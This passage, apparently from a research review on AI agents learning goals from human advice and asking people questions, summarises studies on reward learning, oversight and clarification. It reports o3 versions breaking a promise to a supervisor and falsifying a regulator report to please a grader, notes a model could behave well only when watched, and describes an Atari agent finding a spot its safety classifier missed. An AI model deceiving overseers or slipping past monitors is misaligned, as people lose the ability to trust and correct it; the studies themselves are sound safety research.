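The first inequality holds because a robot that correctly assumes a person is teaching responds as well as possible. The second holds because informative actions help a literal-minded robot at least as much as uninformative ones. The third holds because a literal-minded robot responds as well as possible to a literal person. A robot that mistakes a literal person for a teacher therefore never does better than one that makes the opposite mistake.

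They then used data from 60 people who had moved through a grid of coloured tiles, some of which cost points. Some participants only collected points for themselves. Others knew that a learner would watch them and that they would also receive the learner's points as a bonus. The robot had to infer which colours were safe. Even when people were trying to teach, it did slightly better by taking their actions literally, though the difference was not significant.

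One reason is that people varied. The literal model described 30 percent of the people who were trying to teach better than the pedagogic model did. In simulation, this variation reduced accuracy to 90 percent for the robot that expected teaching, a drop too small to explain the whole result. People must also have differed from the model in other ways. A robot should therefore draw cautious conclusions from advice.

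### Mistaking means for ends

Even a sincere and competent teacher mostly shows how to reach a goal rather than what the goal is. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream. An assistant might conclude that this person likes vegetables and serve more of them. But if the person eats vegetables to stay healthy, they would prefer a healthier ice cream.

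Marklund and colleagues proved that even slight confusion of this kind can lead to the worst possible behaviour. In their three-state example, the agent usually waits in the first state, where it earns nothing. It can try to move to a middle state, where it loses 1 point, and then to a goal state, where it earns a large reward before returning to the start.

Suppose the goal is worth 100 points and an attempt to leave the first state succeeds 1 percent of the time. This cycle then earns an average of 0.97 points per step. Suppose also that the agent's learned reward gives 5 points for the middle state, because people value being on the way to the goal. Under the learned reward, the cycle earns 1.03 points per step and staying in the middle state earns 5, so the agent stays there forever. The person loses 1 point at every step it stays.

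A common way of learning rewards from people's choices can cause this confusion. It assumes that people compare only the rewards in the behaviour they see, but they may also consider what will probably happen next. If they do so when comparing single steps, the learned reward matches the long-term value of each state instead of its immediate reward. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent with a learned reward climbed to the top of a ladder on the way to a key and stayed there. Golivand and colleagues' student had a similar problem in Kangaroo, where it climbed down ladders to climb up them again.

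Advice to go round the rug could mislead a robot in the same way. If the robot concluded that being beside the rug was good in itself, it might circle the rug and never deliver the dishes. Ordinary action advice doesn't carry this risk, but it can't correct a wrong reward either.

### Learning to please the grader

A student that correctly infers what people want may still not pursue it. When a language model is trained with reinforcement learning, the environment reward is the score an automated grader gives its answers. Unlike a Pac-Man student, a language model can reason about where its reward comes from and predict which answers the grader will score highly.

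Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether models act on such predictions. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that contained no safety training, and trained two copies of each on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at all costs and an OpenAI leadership that demanded honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Any difference between the copies would show whose wishes mattered more to the model.

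In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish a coding task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version mostly did what it believed the grader would reward, against the wishes of the company's leadership. The same pattern appeared in a test where the model could falsify a report to regulators.

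The researchers also ran 14 coding tests with harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks. During training, the models increasingly followed the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. Their preferences among the other three changed comparatively little. If later versions had simply absorbed the documents better, those preferences should have become stronger too.

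The evidence for this growth comes from a single training run and mostly short programming tasks. The documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways. In a separate comparison, though, a model that another group had trained to cheat on coding tests was much more sensitive to the grader. Reversing the preferences in the documents shifted its coding style toward the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

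This tendency is hard to train away. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that optimises for the grader's approval behaves just like one that optimises for the developers' aims, so training doesn't penalise it. Correcting such a model may only teach it what the grader checks. A household robot of this kind could go round the rug only when its owner is watching. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning doesn't address this, because it assumes that the robot aims to maximise the person's reward.

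### Blocking catastrophic actions

People can prevent the worst outcomes without conveying the whole goal if they can stop the agent in time. In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), a person watched an agent learn Atari games and blocked any action that would cause a catastrophe. The system replaced each blocked action with a safe one and penalized the agent. The person decided what counted as a catastrophe by choosing what to block, so nobody had to write a definition into the reward function in advance.

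After about four and a half hours, a classifier trained to imitate the person's decisions took over. Unlike a teacher with an advice budget, it kept monitoring the agent for the rest of training. This was necessary because agents that were heavily penalized but not blocked never completely stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, the cause seems to have been that the agent's neural network gradually lost what it had learned about how bad catastrophes were, so the agent had to cause them again to relearn it.

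The classifier prevented every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders, where the forbidden actions were easy to recognise. In Road Runner, where the agent was not supposed to lose a life on the first level, deaths fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame but did not stop. The agent could earn more points by dying at the right moment and repeating part of the level. An early version of the classifier blocked the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found a spot at the top of the screen where the classifier missed the danger. An agent whose reward still favours a forbidden action will tend to find situations that the classifier misses.

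Saunders and colleagues estimated the human labour as

C = t × ρ × N

where t is the time a person needs to judge one state, N is the number of catastrophic examples the classifier needs, and ρ is the number of states the person sees for each such example. In Pong, this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or a little over four hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the catastrophes, ρ rose to about 100,000. Collecting the same 120 examples from an agent that was already this careful would take 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, they estimated at least a year of watching.

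Saunders and colleagues suggest saving a lot of labour by having the agent call the person only near danger, but they add that a rule for when to call must never miss a new kind of catastrophe. Amir and colleagues' rule is far from meeting that requirement, because their Pac-Man students probably missed many of the states where they needed correcting. Missing such a state usually lost the student some points in the game, but a self-driving car that missed one could hit a pedestrian.

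### How saving attention can help

Teaching that saves the teacher's attention can still contribute to alignment. If the reward is right but the agent's experience is too narrow, advice can bring its behaviour closer to what people want. For example, the Pac-Man students that had practised without power pellets learned to pursue a goal that was already in their reward.

Even if the reward is wrong, advice prevents harm as long as the teacher keeps giving it, since every trip around the rug spares the owner damage worth 3. A robot that learns only from its reward needs this advice on every trip, while one that treats advice as evidence about the goal may need it only once. Using the teacher's attention efficiently therefore matters most when the student can learn about values from each piece of advice.

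Such a student should ask when it is unsure what the person wants, not just when a mistake would lose it a lot of reward. *Leveraging Human Input to Enable Robust, Interactive, and Aligned AI Systems* (Brown, 2025) describes research on robots that track this uncertainty and ask for more human input to reduce it. One method interrupts the supervisor less often, so that one person can oversee a fleet of robots. Some robots and language-model agents already ask people directly about their goals.

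But an owner who looks less often has fewer chances to notice a problem that nobody thought of. One who only waited for the robot's calls might never find out that it crosses the rug. Adding a few random calls would help. If the robot also called the owner in a random 1 percent of states and crossed the rug 200 times, the owner would have an 87 percent chance of seeing at least one crossing. The owner could then have the reward itself corrected, so that the robot would keep avoiding the rug after the advice ended.

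## Agents that ask people what they want

A robot carrying dishes can ask its owner "Which way should I go?" or "Do you mind if I drive over the rug?" The answer to the first question is an action for the present state only, like a piece of advice in Pac-Man. The second question is about a requirement the owner never stated, and the answer applies to every later trip. But the robot can ask about the rug only if it suspects that the rug might matter, whereas it can ask which way to go without knowing what it has overlooked.

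The owner's limited attention constrains both. The owner has to stop, understand the question and think of an answer, and someone who supervises several agents can't answer them all at once. A good question about a requirement can replace many requests for actions, but a needless question wastes the owner's time just as a needless call does.

Agents also differ in how they use the answers. A Pac-Man student changes its Q-values after following advice. A language model usually keeps the answer in its context, the text it reads before each response, without changing its parameters. The answer guides the current task, but the model won't have it in the next one unless someone stores it. In *AdviSD*, advice doesn't last the whole task, because it goes into a temporary request rather than the advised model's lasting history.

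### A robot that repairs its reward

Some robots do learn from people's answers. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) studies a robot arm that learns from demonstrations how to carry a cup of coffee across a table. Its reward is a weighted sum of four features: how upright the cup is, its height above the table, and its distances from a laptop and a person.

Someone who concentrates on keeping the cup upright may pass the laptop at very different distances. The robot can't tell whether this person doesn't care about the laptop or just wasn't thinking about it. Merker and colleagues describe the problem by giving each feature φ a weight θ, for how much the person cares, and a number β, for how much attention the person paid to it. The probability of a demonstrated path τ is then

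P(τ) ∝ exp(Σ βθφ(τ))

where the sum runs over the features. If either β or θ is 0, the feature has no effect on the demonstrations, so they look the same in both cases.

The robot looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations. Suppose the cup passes the laptop at 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 centimetres in five demonstrations, and tilts by 2, 3, 3, 3 and 4 degrees. The variances are 250 and 0.5, but the robot can't compare them directly because the units differ. So the researchers simulated people who attended to each feature and people who ignored it, and recorded the usual variance in each case. If a variance of 250 is nine times as likely when people ignore the laptop, the probability that this person ignored it rises from 50 to 90 percent.

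The robot then names the feature ("I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop") and asks for more demonstrations. It relearns the reward, relying mainly on the new demonstrations for that feature and on the old ones for the rest. In simulation, the robot started with ten demonstrations that neglected one or two features and received up to five more. It generally recovered the right reward faster than a robot that asked about random features.

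Twelve people then guided a real robot arm by hand. The robot asked for demonstrations in three ways.

| How the robot asked | Change in normalised reward | Workload score | People who preferred it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without any explanation | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 |
| After showing the path it thought best | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 |
| By naming the neglected feature | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 |

Only naming the feature improved the reward, and the gain was small. The differences in workload and preference were not significant.

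Much of the gain came from how the robot interpreted the demonstrations. When it learned from the same demonstrations without giving the named feature extra weight, the reward fell by 0.017. When the researchers used the extra weighting for all three ways of asking, they no longer differed significantly. The question seems to have helped mainly because it let the robot assume what people were paying attention to.

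The robot in this test always named the right feature, so the test doesn't show how well it would find the gaps in a real person's demonstrations. The robot can ask only about features on its list. In some of the simulations, a language model shortened this list by removing whatever a typical person would consider unnecessary, so the robot might never ask about an owner's unusual concern.

### Whether to search, ask or keep working

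An agent can sometimes find a missing requirement without asking anyone. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, give the example of a manager whose agents each handle one purchase. An agent that doesn't know the longest acceptable delivery time can search earlier orders, ask the manager, or first do work that doesn't depend on the answer, such as calculating costs. It can also go on searching or working while its question waits. Their model has these variables:

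| Variable | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| p | Probability that the records contain the requirement |
| α | Probability that one search finds it, if it is there |
| a | Probability that the person is available in a given period |
| w | Cost of each period of delay |
| c | Cost of one search |
| κ | Cost of interrupting the person with a question |
| η | Cost of the person's time to answer it |

Each failed search makes it less likely that the records contain the requirement. After k failures, the probability that the next search succeeds is

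q(k) = pα(1 − α)^k / (1 − p + p(1 − α)^k)

With p = 0.6 and α = 0.5, this probability is 30 percent at first, 21 percent after one failure and 4 percent after four.

An agent that has asked and has no other work should keep searching while the person is away if

q(k) × (η + w/a) > c

A successful search avoids the penalty for the answer and an average wait of 1/a periods. If w and η are 1, a is 0.5 and c is 0.1, the agent should stop searching after five failures. It should ask at once if κ, the penalty for interrupting, is 1.5 or less, but only after three failed searches if κ is 8.

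An agent with other work to do may have reason to ask sooner. Suppose one search shows whether the records contain the requirement, there is a 50 percent chance that they do, and κ is 1. An agent with nothing else to do should search first, so the person has to answer half the time. An agent with one period of work left should ask immediately, because the person may answer while it works. If the person is away, the agent searches and withdraws its question if it finds the requirement. The person now answers 75 percent of the time, but this is still the best policy overall. The number of questions is therefore a poor measure of how well an agent uses a person's attention.

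When several agents share one person, the best question to answer first depends on all the others. In one example, purchase A is urgent and its agent has a 75 percent chance of finding the requirement, while purchase B is less urgent and its agent has a 10 percent chance. With only these two purchases, the manager should answer A first. If a third purchase arrives that only the manager can resolve, the manager should answer B first and let A's agent search, since it will probably succeed and leave the manager free for the third. This problem did not arise with the 2016 asking rules because they involved only one student.

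Working out the best decision for many agents takes too much computing. Wang and colleagues instead calculate the lowest possible cost V of each task alone and of each pair of tasks that share the person. The extra cost of sharing is

Δ(i,j) = V(i,j) − V(i) − V(j)

Suppose the person is available half the time and two tasks need only an answer, with delay costs of 4 and 1 per period. The less urgent task waits two periods longer on average than it would alone, so the extra cost, Δ, is 2. The researchers' Pairwise Coordination Policy estimates the total remaining cost by adding up the single-task costs and all these extra costs. In each period, it picks the decision with the lowest expected total. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, its cost was on average 0.07 percent above the lowest possible.

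### The procurement study

Wang and colleagues also tested the policy with language-model agents that each had to choose, from four suppliers, the cheapest that could meet an unstated deadline. Every search returned six documents, but they included the real deadline only if the search succeeded. Four agents shared one simulated human, a script that always gave the correct answer. The researchers ran ten groups of four purchases in each setting, and the table shows the average cost.

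| Human available | Cost of a search | Pairwise policy | Same policy, ignoring the cost of sharing | Always ask | Search once, then ask |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always | 0.1 | 12.6 | 12.9 | 13.4 | 20.1 |
| Always | 1.5 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 25.3 |
| 25% of periods | 0.1 | 31.5 | 33.1 | 42.1 | 44.5 |
| 25% of periods | 1.5 | 40.3 | 46.6 | 46.6 | 45.4 |

Accounting for the other agents' need for the human helped most when the human was rarely available and the search cost was high. A search that has a cost of 1.5 and succeeds 24 percent of the time isn't worthwhile for one agent alone, so agents that ignored the others asked all four questions and never searched. Agents using the pairwise policy searched 3.6 times and asked three questions on average, because a successful search also freed the human for the other agents.

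Savings in this setting averaged 11.2 percent but varied widely between the ten groups, with a standard deviation of 27.2 percentage points. The more reliable evidence is that the model had predicted a similar saving, 9.4 percent. The agents made no mistakes in any of their 640 purchases, so the results reflect only the timing of searches and questions. Real people misunderstand questions and change their minds, and real agents often guess instead of asking, which the model doesn't allow.

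The model also assumes that an agent can tell which work doesn't depend on the missing requirement. This may be hard in programming, where one assumption can affect many parts of a program. *SWE-Clar* (2026) compared agents that asked all their questions before writing code with agents that could also ask while writing it. Agents using one model succeeded on 30 tasks only when they asked beforehand and on 7 only when they could continue asking. With another model, the numbers were 29 and 3. This may be because late answers kept changing decisions the agents had already built on.

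### A budget for questions

A simpler way to protect a person's attention is to limit the number of questions. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) tested limits of one, two and three questions per task with eight language models. The customer service tasks covered retail, airlines, telecoms and online shopping. Another language model played the customers, who revealed their preferences only when an agent asked. Required exchanges, such as identity checks, did not count toward the limit.

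They measured the effort of the questions in a conversation as

Σ [1 + (1 − r/20) + (1 − v/10)]

where r is how easy a question is to read, from 0 to 20, and v is how much it is worth asking, from 0 to 10. A language model gave both scores. A question gets a high v only if the task requires the answer, the customer can give it, and the agent can't find it in the conversation or with its tools. For example, a clear question about a shopper's size might get r = 18 and v = 9, for a cost of 1.2. A rambling request for a price that is already on the product page might get r = 10 and v = 1, for a cost of 2.4.

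| Question limit | Reduction in attention cost | Share of task reward kept | Share of the gain from asking kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 73% | 86% | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 92% | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 94% | 80% |

Agents that asked nothing already earned about 70 percent of the reward, so the share of total reward makes limits on questions look better than they are. Agents limited to one question gained only half as much from asking as agents without a limit. Still, the extra questions that agents asked without a limit earned only about half as much reward per unit of attention as their questions did on average.

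A fixed limit was far more effective than telling the models to ask sparingly, which reduced the cost by only 16 percent. Zhang and colleagues also had agents check each proposed question against a record of the customer's earlier answers. This lowered the cost by another 13 percent with little loss of reward.

To test the cost measure, two annotators compared 60 pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions. Excluding ties, they judged the higher-cost conversation more tiring 75 percent of the time. The value score alone matched their judgements 73.6 percent of the time, so the reading score added little. The annotators only read the conversations, and people who have to answer the questions might judge them differently.

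The models also differed in how much they gained from each question. In the telecom tasks without a limit, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per task and gained 5.5 points of reward over not asking, while GPT-6-Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9.

An agent that takes up little of a person's attention has not necessarily asked about everything that matters. In the shopping tasks, customers held back an average of 7.1 requirements, and agents that could ask unlimited questions learned only 31 percent of them. Answers may also help agents finish tasks more than they help them avoid harm. *AM-Bench* (2026) estimates that answering agents' questions would raise task completion by 15.4 percentage points when the goal is unclear, but would raise compliance by only 4.5 points when the missing information is a constraint. A rule against driving over the rug is one such constraint.

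### How often Claude Code asks

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) studied real use of Claude Code, the company's programming agent. In a sample of 500,000 sessions, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. People also interrupted it more often on complex tasks, but the increase was smaller, and Claude Code stopped to ask more often than they interrupted.

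Claude Code made many of these stops for reasons other than unstated requirements. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35 percent of stops) or to gather test results and other diagnostic information (21 percent). Only 13 percent of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. Another 12 percent were to request passwords or other access, and 11 percent to get approval for an action.

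People with about 10 sessions of experience interrupted Claude Code in 5 percent of turns, and more experienced users in about 9 percent. A turn lasts from when Claude Code starts working until it stops. By their 750th session, users let it act without approving each step in over 40 percent of sessions, compared with about 20 percent for people with fewer than 50 sessions. Anthropic explains both changes as a shift from checking every action in advance to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which would lead to more interruptions.

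The default settings at the time required people to approve every action. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that an automated check now reviews actions by default instead, so the February figures may not describe current use.

The usage data can't show whether Claude Code asked the right questions. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Code may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessarily, and the counts leave out questions it should have asked but didn't. Users most often interrupted to correct Claude Code or give it missing technical context, which accounted for 32 percent of interruptions. A timely question might have prevented some of these, but the figure combines cases of missing information with plain mistakes.

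An agent that is wrong but confident has no reason to ask the user what they want. In one session from *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real programming sessions, a user asked an agent to update a project's description file. The agent began running installation commands instead, and the user interrupted and repeated the request word for word. The request was already clear, so the agent had nothing to ask about and the user had to notice the mistake.

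### Models that seldom ask

Claude Code often asks questions, whereas the models in *How to Train Your Advisor*, first published in October 2025, rarely called on their adviser. Training could explain the difference, because Anthropic trains Claude to ask about ambiguous tasks. The situations also differ, because the adviser was a small language model rather than the person who had set the task.

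The researchers avoided the problem in their programming test by sending advice after every five actions. With this advice, Gemini 3 Pro needed an average of 26.3 steps instead of 31.7 and solved about as many tasks. A fixed schedule works with a program that is always available, but it would interrupt a person whether or not the model needed help.

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) measured how often models ask when instructions for managing computer systems are incomplete, for example when they don't specify which of several failed servers to repair. Anthropic's Haiku model asked in 38.3 percent of runs with one agent program and 44.5 percent with another. DeepSeek-v4 asked in 1.7 percent and went ahead with an action in 83 percent. Haiku's similar rates with both programs suggest that the tendency to ask depends mostly on the model. When agents stopped without asking, they usually left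 the task undone and almost never refused openly.

Models that ask for clarification can still ask for too much or too little. In *LHAW* (2026), which gave agents long tasks with information missing, GPT-5.2 asked for more clarification than it needed in 38 percent of the trials where it asked anything. Gemini models asked for too little in 31 percent. Across all models, 26 percent of trials had too little clarification, compared with 48 percent among failed tasks.

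### Helpers that step in too soon

A language model acting as the teacher tends to make the opposite mistake and help too much. *AI Assistants Overassist* (Teo, Jain and colleagues, July 2026) compared how people and language models help a student solve puzzles. The student was a small language model that wrote out its reasoning. The helper saw this text 50 characters at a time and could step in once with a message.

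The comparison used 30 brain teasers, four language models and 25 people who each helped with six puzzles.

| | People | Language models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stepped in | 74% | 94% |
| Average share of the reasoning seen before stepping in | 74% | 24% |
| Stepped in when the student would have been right anyway | 37% | 72% |
| Messages that revealed the full solution | 5.4% | 14.2% |
| Messages that nearly gave the solution away | 29.7% | 45.1% |

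Part of the difference may come from effort, since writing a message is more work for a person than for a program. But language models still stepped in early even when the researchers told them to step in only if truly necessary.

When the models could see the student's full reasoning and whether its answer was right, they became much more selective and never stepped in on puzzles the student would have solved. Similarly, Pac-Man teachers wasted less advice when they knew the student's intended action. Another group of 25 people, given the same information as the models, still stepped in on 40 percent of the puzzles the student would have solved, sometimes to praise the student or to point out a faulty step on the way to a correct answer.

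The early help improved the student's answers. Across a larger set of 1,500 puzzles, mathematics problems and programming errors, 25.5 percent of the models' messages turned a wrong answer into a right one, while 5.4 percent did the reverse. But the help did not carry over to new problems that required the same skill. Compared with a student that had seen no earlier problem, accuracy changed by −2 percentage points in mathematics, −4 in programming and +4 in brain teasers, with no significant gain in any of them. Teo and colleagues suggest that the messages were too specific to the original problem. The student also had only the text of the earlier problem to learn from, and its parameters never changed, so a student that keeps training, or a person, might benefit more.
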